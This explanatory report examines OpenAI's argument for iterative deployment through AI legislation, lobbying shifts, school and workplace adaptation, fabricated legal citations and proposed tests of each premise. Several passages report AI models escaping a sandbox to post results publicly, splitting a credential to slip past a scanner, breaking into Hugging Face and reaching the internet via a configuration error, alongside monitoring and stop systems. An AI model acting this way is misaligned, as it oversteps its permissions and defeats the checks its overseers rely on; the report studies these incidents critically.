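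New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar aims and applies from January 2027. Illinois had its own frontier safety law by September 2026. OpenAI's public policy agenda groups it with the other two as a law centred on transparency and public reporting about catastrophic risk. On 9 September 2026, Newsom also signed two bills on independent auditing. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026), SB 813 creates a way to designate independent evaluators but does not oblige developers to hire them, and AB 1405 does not require auditors to register until January 2029.

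Some politicians in Washington have tried to stop states from making AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a ban on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1 (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). But in December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered "onerous" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

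Congress had no broad bill on frontier models until June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers would have to hire auditors every six months and could face penalties of $1 million per violation per day. In return, states would lose for three years the power to regulate how developers build AI. In July, the safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the bills from the package had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, and that Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

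The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Four years after ChatGPT's launch, the United States still had no federal law imposing safety duties on frontier developers.

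### What OpenAI supported and opposed

In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license models above a certain level of capability, be able to revoke those licences, and require independent audits.

At about the same time, OpenAI was trying to weaken the EU AI Act. Jess Weatherbed of The Verge, citing documents obtained by Time, reported that the company had asked for several amendments and that legislators adopted some of them. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. This was compatible with Altman's call for licences, which concerned future models more capable than GPT-3, but it meant that OpenAI could favour regulation in general while opposing the rules that would have affected its products soonest.

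OpenAI also opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. It argued that Congress, not individual states, should regulate the risks of frontier models, and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Axios (2025) wrote that by March 2025 AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to asking for policies that would help them grow and compete with China. That month Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed to the White House that developers who voluntarily cooperated with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. In May Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

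OpenAI reversed much of this on 9 September 2026, when it called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, including common tests, independent assessment and incident reports (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). According to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, OpenAI also wanted models to pass evaluations before deployment, which is close to what Altman had rejected 16 months earlier. The company also endorsed four California bills. It had previously lobbied against some of them, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

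OpenAI said it had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. This is plausible, since its own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. But OpenAI also had other reasons, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public and faced growing political pressure. Critics close to the White House said that the large developers wanted rules that would raise costs for smaller competitors. OpenAI anticipated that criticism by proposing that the rules cover only the few companies building the most powerful models.

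Even if one accepts OpenAI's explanation, it poses a problem for the adaptation claim. Legislatures have needed about three years to put binding rules into effect, so a company that supports such rules only once dangerous capabilities have arrived is asking for them too late. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends making policy "openly and repeatedly", starting with basic safeguards and adding stronger rules as experience accumulates. SB 1047 could have been an early version of such a policy, but OpenAI helped to defeat it.

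### Early attention and late rules

Supporters of iterative deployment can point to how little lawmakers did before ChatGPT's launch. Researchers had published warnings about advanced AI for years, and developers had been able to use GPT-3 since 2020, but there had been no summit, safety institute or US law on frontier models. All three followed ChatGPT, the first two within a year. GPT-4 and prominent scientists' warnings in 2023 also contributed, but ChatGPT had already given politicians an example they could try for themselves. Parliament's change of position would be hard to explain without ChatGPT.

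Critics can point to how long the EU took to gain enforcement powers, shown in the last columns of the table. It wrote its rules for general-purpose models with GPT-4 in mind, but could not enforce them until 41 months after GPT-4's release. By then, developers had moved on to agents that could work for days and break into other companies' systems. The powers took effect three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. An association of small technology businesses described Europe's response to the attack as "silence" (Joana Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

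The rules are probably less out of date than they look in the table. The EU's definition of systemic risk covers loss of control and cyberattacks, so it applies to the agents of 2026 as well as to GPT-4. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which officials can update without amending the law. The years of preparation also gave the EU an office of more than 125 people, and the Commission sent its first formal questions about safety less than seven weeks after the Hugging Face attack, which it could not have done in 2023.

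The delays nevertheless suggest that the release sped up only part of the lawmaking process. Public use of ChatGPT persuaded politicians that AI mattered, so they proposed rules sooner. It did much less to shorten the later steps, in which governments negotiate the text, companies lobby, officials write standards and regulators hire people who understand the models. If the release brought stronger systems forward by six months to a year, as rivals' plans suggest, lawmakers needed to save at least that much time overall to come out ahead. They may have done so in Europe, because without ChatGPT the Act might have contained only the Council's unfinished provisions, and a proper regime would have had to wait for a later amendment. The case is weaker in the United States, where the one federal duty that the early attention produced ended before developers were releasing models large enough to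 fall under it.

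## How schools, employers and the public adjusted

Teachers, managers and professionals can prepare for AI without waiting for a legislature. Their preparation is better judged by adaptation, meaning that people and institutions have skills, rules and safeguards that fit a tool, than by adoption, which means only that people use it. ChatGPT's user numbers measure adoption, but a student who pastes homework questions into the chatbot and copies out the answers has not adapted to it. Premise 4 of OpenAI's argument requires adaptation, since careless use of weak systems does little to prepare anyone for stronger ones.

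Hardly anyone used a chatbot for school or work before November 2022, so use was bound to grow faster than preparation at first. OpenAI's argument depends on whether preparation has since begun to catch up.

### Bans and detectors in schools

New York City, the largest school district in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on its networks and devices in early January 2023, about five weeks after the launch. Students could still use it at home and on their phones. On 18 May, less than five months later, the schools chancellor, David Banks, dropped the ban, a quick reversal for an institution of that size. He wrote that the city's first reaction had overlooked the tool's potential and that students would need to understand such tools at work. Lifting the ban did not settle what students may do with a chatbot or how teachers should set and mark work.

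Many teachers hoped to use software to identify students who had cheated. OpenAI released a free classifier for this purpose on 31 January 2023. In the company's own tests, it labelled 26% of AI-written texts and 9% of human-written ones as probably AI-written. At those rates, if ChatGPT had written 20 of a class's 100 essays, a teacher would catch about five of the 20 cheats and wrongly suspect about seven of the 80 honest students. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July because of its low accuracy.

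Other companies' detectors had faults too. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven of them on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly labelled an average of 61% of the essays as machine-written. In surveys by RAND, an American research organisation, half of the students surveyed said they worried about being falsely accused of cheating with AI.

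### Rules and training for students

RAND found that the share of American students from middle school to college who used AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025, according to eSchool News' *AI for homework* (2026). Most of the increase was in middle and high schools.

School rules were much less common. Only about 30% of students said their school had a schoolwide AI policy, according to *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*, a summary by the California School Boards Association. K-12 Dive reported that 9% of middle schoolers and 7% of high schoolers said their school permitted AI for homework. Other students who used AI for homework were not necessarily breaking a rule, because their school may not have had one or may have left the decision to each teacher. Students had formed their own views in the meantime, and four in five thought that using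 AI to understand an assignment was not cheating.

Training for teachers has spread faster than training for students. RAND found that 23% of school districts had trained teachers in AI by the autumn of 2023 and 48% a year later. In its later surveys, 35% of district leaders said they trained students, and 19% of students said they had received guidance from their teachers. Meanwhile, AI use by both students and teachers had grown by more than 15 percentage points in one to two years, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026).

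Education Week (2026) reported that two other national surveys found a shortage of guidance. Britebound, a nonprofit that helps students plan their careers, questioned 3,000 students aged 13 to 18 in late 2025. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for healthy use of technology by young people, commissioned a survey of teenagers in April and May 2026. Both organisations have a stake in the subject, but their results agree with RAND's.

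The gap in schools has therefore widened since 2022, as student use has grown from almost nothing to a majority while rules and training have reached only a minority of students. It may now be narrowing, as a researcher told Education Week in an April 2026 interview about a survey of young people that more schools were giving students rules than a year earlier. However, the surveys differ in their questions and respondents, so it is unclear from them whether the trend turned, or exactly when.

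### Whether students learn more with AI

In the autumn of 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how AI affects learning in a randomised trial with almost 1,000 high school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with only their books and notes. Another used a plain chat interface to GPT-4, much like ChatGPT. A third used a tutoring version of GPT-4, which had hints from teachers and instructions not to give the answer away. During practice, students with the plain version scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. All three groups then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the plain version scored 17% lower and those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same.

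Students who had used the plain version did not think they had learned less, and it took a controlled trial to show that they had. This fits poorly with the adaptation claim that people discover AI's drawbacks by using it.

Two other trials found gains. In one, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues had 194 Harvard physics students take one lesson at home with an AI tutor built for the course and another in a classroom with group exercises. Half the students used the tutor first. Students learned more with the tutor, by 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations depending on how the gain was estimated. Even a gain of 0.73 would move an average student above roughly three quarters of the class. But the students were tested straight after each lesson, so the trial did not measure how much they remembered weeks later, and students at most schools are not like Harvard's.

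In the other trial, held in Nigeria in 2024, the World Bank offered secondary school students six weeks of after-school English sessions with a GPT-4 chatbot and a teacher to guide them. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with those of students who weren't offered the sessions, enough to move an average student to about the 59th percentile. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so part of the gain may have come from the teachers and the additional time.

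In both successful trials, educators had designed the tool or the lessons around it. Most students instead used a plain chatbot, the kind that did harm in Turkey. OpenAI added a study mode in July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's launch. It leads students through a problem with questions and hints, but they can switch it off.

Between February and December 2025, the share of students who feared that AI was harming their critical thinking rose from 48% to 68% in middle school and from 55% to 65% in high school, according to Education Week. Heather Schwartz of RAND pointed out that students' belief does not prove that AI is causing this harm. More students also used AI for homework that year, which suggests that awareness of a risk does not by itself change behaviour.

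### Training and rules at work

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI, but it changed the question in November 2025, so figures from before and after are not comparable. The old question covered AI used "in producing goods or services", and the new one covers AI used "in any business function", according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Under the old wording, adoption grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in a year (Federal Reserve, 2026), which implies a rise from about 5.7% to 9.6% of firms. Under the new wording, the share was about 18% at the end of 2025, so the apparent doubling within a few months came largely from the new question. The share had reached 22% by the end of July 2026, according to Tran's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

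Workers have often adopted AI before their employers. In November 2025, about 41% of people in a national survey said they used generative AI for work (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed answers from about 117,000 firms, roughly a tenth of those the Census Bureau had approached, and found that staff sometimes used AI for their tasks even though the firm did not report using it. These workers are presumably the least likely to have training or rules for using AI. Of the firms that reported using AI, 57% applied it in only three or fewer business functions.

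In surveys by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the share of service firms in its region using AI rose from 25% in 2024 to 40% in 2025 and 61% in 2026, according to the bank's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). About a third of those users retrained staff in 2025, according to TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?*, and just over a third did in 2026. The share of all service firms that used AI without retraining anyone therefore rose from about 27% in 2025 to about 40% in 2026.

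Some of these firms may not have needed to retrain anyone, since in the median service firm that used AI, only 17% of workers used it. A few firms may have trained their workers earlier. Many of the employers that did provide training taught staff to check AI's output and protect confidential data.

Written rules for using AI at work are also uneven. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries around the start of 2025. Among employees, 47% said they had received some AI training and 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Two thirds of those who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy.

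The evidence from New York suggests that the gap at work is still widening, and the training that exists may not stay useful for long. Tran reported that most of the 40 businesses that had applied for South Dakota's AI training grants by July 2026 wanted basic instruction, and that advanced courses go out of date quickly because the tools change. Preparedness can decay in the same way in the simple model above.

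### The dispute over young workers' jobs

Few economists think AI has reduced overall employment so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no such effect, but it also cites evidence of harm to particular groups. On one online platform, for example, writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. The main disagreement is about people at the start of their careers.

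*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) summarises payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of American workers. It ranks occupations by how much of the work generative AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more.

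Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such damage. They used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to study unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Unemployment always rises in those months as new graduates look for work, so they compared it with the previous four summers and found no jump. It also had not risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added almost two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

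The two results conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. If a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer takes a job in a shop, employment in an exposed occupation falls, but the graduate is not unemployed. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) provides evidence that this happens. It rates each college major's exposure by the jobs its graduates used to take. In the Census Bureau's version of the paper, employment soon after college fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for graduates of the most exposed majors, partly because they moved to lower-paying sectors.

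Fairlie and Wu's design would also miss a gradual decline that had begun by 2023, because the summers they used for comparison would already include part of it. Household surveys reach few recent graduates, so a modest increase in their unemployment might be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

Whether AI caused the shortfall is much less certain. David Deming, the Harvard economist who worked on the study of ChatGPT use, told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release. He suspects remote work, which makes it harder for managers to train beginners. The New York Fed estimated that remote work explains 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic, according to The Daily Upside. Fairlie and Wu also found some sign of a link with remote work.

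Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains after they control for remote work, and that it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. They also find it where people use AI to automate tasks but not where they use it to assist workers. But they concede that the gap shrinks once they account for education, that some of the trends began before AI was in wide use, and that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Exposed young workers have probably fallen behind, with AI as one of several causes, but the size of its effect is unknown.

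The length of the dispute bears on the adaptation claim, because a society has to identify a problem before it can respond. Almost four years after ChatGPT's launch, economists still disagree about whether this problem exists. Measurement has at least become faster, since Brynjolfsson's group now updates its main results every month. None of these studies measures whether young people are better prepared for a changed job market than they were in 2022.

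### Awareness, worry and the ability to recognise AI

The Pew Research Center, which surveys representative samples of Americans, found that the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025. Over the same period, the share who felt more concerned than excited about its growing role in daily life rose from 38% to 50%. That share had already reached 52% by August 2023, and Americans did not become noticeably more worried after the first year, even though models became much more capable. The increases in awareness and concern support OpenAI's claim that using AI draws people into the debate, though news coverage must have contributed too.

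Trust has fallen elsewhere as well. The Melbourne researchers compared their results in 17 countries with a survey from just before ChatGPT's release. The share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, while the share worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. Two thirds of employees use AI without checking its accuracy, so although some of this distrust may be healthy caution, it is not good evidence that people use AI skillfully.

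In Pew's 2025 survey, 76% of Americans thought it very or extremely important to be able to recognise AI-made content, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could. Research supports their doubts. Alexander Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 studies of deepfakes and similar material and found that people judged correctly about 56% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. In an online quiz run by Microsoft researchers, about 12,500 people distinguished real images from AI-made ones with 62% accuracy.

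It is no easier to tell AI from a person in conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was which. The judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model released in February 2025, for the human 73% of the time when it had been instructed to play a particular character.

A small study by Jenna Russell and colleagues supports the adaptation claim. They asked people to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by a person or by AI. The majority verdict of five people who often used chatbots for writing was wrong on only one article, while people who rarely used chatbots did little better than chance. Heavy use seems to teach people to recognize AI prose, which a briefing paper probably could not do, although people with a good ear for style may also be more drawn to chatbots. Most people use AI less than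 these five did. Public awareness of AI has grown, but nobody has given the same recognition test to a representative sample every year since 2022, so it is unclear whether this skill has kept pace with the models, whose writing has become harder to spot.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers had an early and very public warning about relying on ChatGPT. In the spring of 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, admitted that he had used ChatGPT to research a brief that cited court decisions the chatbot had made up. In June the judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the story would "inoculate" lawyers and other professionals against the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that hope naive.

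Damien Charlotin, who teaches law in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about material that AI invented, most often false citations. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases on the list in mid-2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 by the end of December, about 90% of them decided that year. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported 1,600 by June 2026, and there were 2,184 on 10 October, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company.

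These errors are a useful sign of professional habits because lawyers can guard against them just by looking up each case before citing it. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite judges' orders on AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Lawyers who switch to specialised tools still need to check, since legal research products that look up real documents gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time in a study cited by the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

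The list is an imperfect measure. It includes people who represent themselves in court, depends partly on readers sending in cases, and misses every invention that no judge noticed. A growing total also does not show that lawyers are becoming more careless, because more of them use AI each year. The list grew by about 80 cases a month in the second half of 2025 and by about 155 a month from then until October 2026, with no clear acceleration during 2026. If lawyers' use of AI kept rising in 2026, a steady number of new cases would mean that a smaller share of AI-assisted filings contained inventions. The harm has plainly grown since 2022, but whether lawyers have become more careful is unknown because nobody counts how many filings they write with AI.

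## What evidence could show the argument wrong

Most of OpenAI's argument is hard to test, for much the same reason that it is hard to tell whether lawyers have become more careful with AI. Some of ChatGPT's effects are visible, but either nobody has collected the figures needed to judge their scale, or an AI company has them and keeps them private. One can still say what evidence would count against each premise.

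### A test for each premise

| Premise | Would count against it | Would count for it | Data needed | Do the data exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests miss much of what matters | Testers had predicted nearly all the serious faults found after release | Many serious faults were on nobody's list | Dated predictions and a full record of faults | Partly, inside OpenAI |
| 2. Real use reveals some of it | Doctors, courts or journalists find most serious harms before the developer does | The developer's monitoring finds them first | Who noticed each fault, and when | For publicised cases only |
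| 3. Lessons carry over | Repaired faults return, or old safeguards fail on new models | Tests based on one model predict how the next behaves in use | The same tests on successive models, and failure rates in use | Partly, but OpenAI sometimes changes its tests |
| 4. People and institutions adapt to AI they can use | People with early access cope no better than people who only received warnings | They cope better | Repeated tests of skill in both groups | Hardly any |
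| 5. Mistakes are still correctable | Irreversible harm, or near misses that take longer to contain | Developers contain failures early and with room to spare | A full record of near misses | Developers choose what to disclose |
| 6. Release does not speed up dangerous AI by more than it helps | Rivals launch sooner and test less, and adaptation does not speed up to match | Rivals keep to their plans, or adaptation gains at least as much | Rivals' plans and testing times before and after a release | Mostly secret |

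A single fault discovered by users is enough to make Premise 2 true. The more useful test is how much public use reveals that a smaller trial would have missed.

Testing premise 4, the adaptation claim, requires a comparison group. In September 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that "no one is prepared" for the consequences if machine intelligence keeps rising rapidly, according to The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’*. His statement does not show that the adaptation claim has failed, because he was writing about systems still to come, and people might have been even less prepared without ChatGPT.

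A disaster would be the decisive evidence against premise 5, so developers can't wait for that evidence. A record without disasters is only weak evidence that the premise is true. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier model launches before he resigned, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. If each launch had carried a 5% risk of disaster, there would still have been a 54% chance that none of the 12 caused one. The early launches are even weaker evidence if later models are riskier. Robinson concluded in October 2026 that "the time for trial and error is over" and that AI needs safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

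Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they provide more evidence. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, he or she said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an allegation, and the number alone does not show how close any incident came to lasting harm. The essay on OpenAI's safety philosophy published by MIRI says that people can test a theory of danger by checking its other predictions, and have no scientific duty to run an experiment that might kill everyone.

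### OpenAI's condition for changing course

In February 2023 OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. Its examples of harms were empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and "accelerating an unsafe race".

Evidence that rivals launched sooner because of a release and took less care would show that the release had accelerated an unsafe race. Some evidence of both appeared early. In January 2023, the press reported that Google planned to speed up its ethics reviews, and Altman criticised the plan on Twitter. But OpenAI's condition concerns the balance of benefits and harms, so the company could accept that it had accelerated a race and still think the benefits were larger. OpenAI has not published how it weighs the two, so nobody outside the company can establish that the balance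 has shifted.

The decision was OpenAI's to make, but in the same post the company called for independent audits before new systems were released, and for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, release a model or withdraw it. Such standards would have given outsiders some say. When OpenAI described its safety reviews in November 2026, it still did not say that anyone outside the organisation had to approve its decisions.

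OpenAI did not explain why it set no threshold. It wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which suggests that any number would have been a guess. A threshold might also have constrained OpenAI but not its rivals. These are fair reasons not to give a number, but OpenAI could still have named the signs it would watch for and someone to review them. It later set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its Preparedness Framework, but those cover what a model can do and not how other companies respond to its release.

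In November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". He did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Eight days later, Altman and Brockman proposed evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each new threshold. Their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, gives no numbers. It also leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments would play, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out.

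All three favour using perplexity together with other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score is better. On a logarithmic version, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI calculated the scores on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Perplexity also misses what a model gains from later stages of training, so a limit based on it alone would have missed most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The two models scored almost the same although they came out nearly three years apart, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

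Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI was increasingly making safety decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. This is a serious problem for the 2023 condition, because a company that can't see how carefully its rivals work can't tell whether a race has become unsafe. Pachocki came close to saying that it had when he wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. That month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models at what Altman and Brockman called "a real competitive cost". The pause is evidence that OpenAI will sometimes change its plans, but it paused to work on its own safety and security, and has not said that it ever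 held back a release because of the effect on rivals.

### Whether the argument can fail

Even with good data, the argument would be untestable if its defenders counted every result in its favour. They can say that a smooth release shows early release is safe, and that a bad one taught the developer something.

In July 2026, OpenAI published a post about a long-running model. The company had asked the model to work on a public benchmark and to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on a public website. In another task, a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model, so the model split the credential into two fragments to get it past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".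 If the model had behaved well, OpenAI could also have cited that as a success for careful deployment.

An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer with a good release policy has a 30% chance of a serious incident in any year, and a developer with a bad policy has a 60% chance. Someone who is initially 50% confident that a developer's policy is good should be 64% confident after a year without a serious incident, and 33% confident after a year with one. Whatever the numbers, the two outcomes cannot both raise confidence in the same claim.

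A defender can reply that the two results support different premises. A release without incidents is some evidence that mistakes are still correctable, and an incident that tests missed is evidence that tests don't catch every problem. This reply is legitimate if the defender also counts each result against any premise it weakens. For example, the failures that OpenAI reported in July supported premise 1 but counted against premise 3, because some older safeguards did not work on the new model.

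In The Hill's *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi called gradual iterative deployment "utterly empty as a safety measure", since releasing a faulty product repeatedly does not repair it. He is right about release by itself, but OpenAI also claims to repair the faults it finds. That claim can be tested, which gives OpenAI's defenders their best answer to the charge that no evidence could show the argument wrong. If the company is learning, the same kind of failure should become rarer and the company should detect the remaining failures faster. If neither happens over several releases, that is evidence against the claim that OpenAI is learning, however it interprets each incident.

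The results so far are mixed. OpenAI reported in July that training the model to do better on tests built from its failures had made it safer in use, and that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks after restoring access. In September, however, another research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. This counts as a recurrence if the category is "a model gets outside its permitted environment", but not if it is "a model defeats a sandbox in order to post its results". OpenAI would have to define the categories before the next incident, because afterwards it is easy to find a definition under which nothing has recurred.

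Detection seems to have improved. An automated monitor discovered the September incident, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, whereas OpenAI's staff had missed warning signs for weeks before the Hugging Face attack. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being told to, as Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs*. The stop time is a good example of a test OpenAI could fail, but it covers only the last step, after a problem has been recognised. A fast stop would have helped little in the summer, when the delay came from people not recognising what they had seen.

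The result also depends on whether one counts incidents or calculates their rate. If use triples while incidents rise from four to six, the rate has halved, which supports the learning claim. But the public has suffered more incidents, and if each could do more damage than before, premise 5 is weaker despite the learning.

### Comparisons with people who had no access

Measuring the effect of releasing ChatGPT requires knowing what would have happened without it. OpenAI released the chatbot in much of the world on the same day, and other events that affected AI, such as the release of GPT-4 and changes in interest rates, happened soon before or after. The release also affected people who never used ChatGPT. Baidu hurried to build a chatbot in China, where ChatGPT was not officially available, so researchers can't learn how rivals would have behaved if OpenAI had waited, even by studying a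 country without access. Comparisons between countries are therefore little help with premise 6, but they can provide some evidence about how access changes what people do.

Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT in 2023 is the best-known natural experiment. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the daily work of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a code-sharing site. After the block began, less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The study's first draft, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), instead emphasised a drop in new software releases that lasted about two working days. *Beyond Code* (2025) used both the block and its end, with programmers in France or Portugal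 for comparison, and cautioned that differences between the countries' users might bias the result.

These studies are about programmers' output, knowledge sharing and skills, and a month is too short for a school or a ministry to adapt. Italians had also already used ChatGPT for four months before the block. Some people can get round a block, so research described in *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) counted new users of Tor, software that hides a person's location.

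Other researchers have used countries where ChatGPT was never officially available as a comparison. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, with similar Russian and Chinese sites and with mathematics forums. Activity on Stack Overflow fell significantly after ChatGPT's release. But *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no fall in requests for information on Reddit. Its results rule out a decline of more than 3.4%, compared with a published estimate of 25% for Stack Overflow. A finding from one website or profession may therefore not apply to another, and a test of the adaptation claim would need to cover several.

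A developer could create a better comparison by choosing at random which of 200 school districts receive a new tool first, waiting six months, and then giving students in both groups the same exercises without AI. This would test premise 4 directly for that tool, although six months might be too short to see slow changes. It would not show how the launch affected competitors.

Another comparison is possible when a developer first releases a model to a few organisations. The later public release added little to the developer's knowledge if those organisations found 18 of the 20 serious faults known a year later, but a lot if they found only five. Mizrahi recommends something similar when he compares AI with medicines, which companies test on consenting volunteers in several phases before general sale. His analogy partly supports OpenAI's argument, because researchers also study medicines after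 approval for long-term effects in a larger population. But they do so only after trials have shown that the medicine is reasonably safe and effective.

Forecasts can help where no comparison group exists, but OpenAI did not publish enough of its GPT-4 forecasts for anyone to check them. Suppose it had asked its forecasters how many rivals would launch a similar model within six months if it released GPT-4 in March, and how many if it waited until September. Since GPT-4 came out in March, only the first forecast could have been checked, but if it had proved accurate, there would have been some reason to trust the same forecasters on the second.

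Pachocki wrote in November 2026 that new capabilities might appear when models reach a score of 0.68 to 0.70 on the logarithmic version of perplexity, but that he did not know which ones. Almost any new ability would fit that prediction, so it is too vague to be useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. If he is right, the smooth curve of past scores is a poor guide to what the next model will be able to do, which counts against premise 3.

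### Measurements to fix before a release

A developer could make its next release a fairer test of the argument by committing in advance to a few measurements and to what each result would mean.

| Measurement | How to calculate it | Result that would count against the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect harm | Days from the first known case to the developer's first alert, and from the alert to a repair | No improvement over several releases |
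| Recurrence | Failures of a kind defined in advance, per million hours of use | No fall after a repair |
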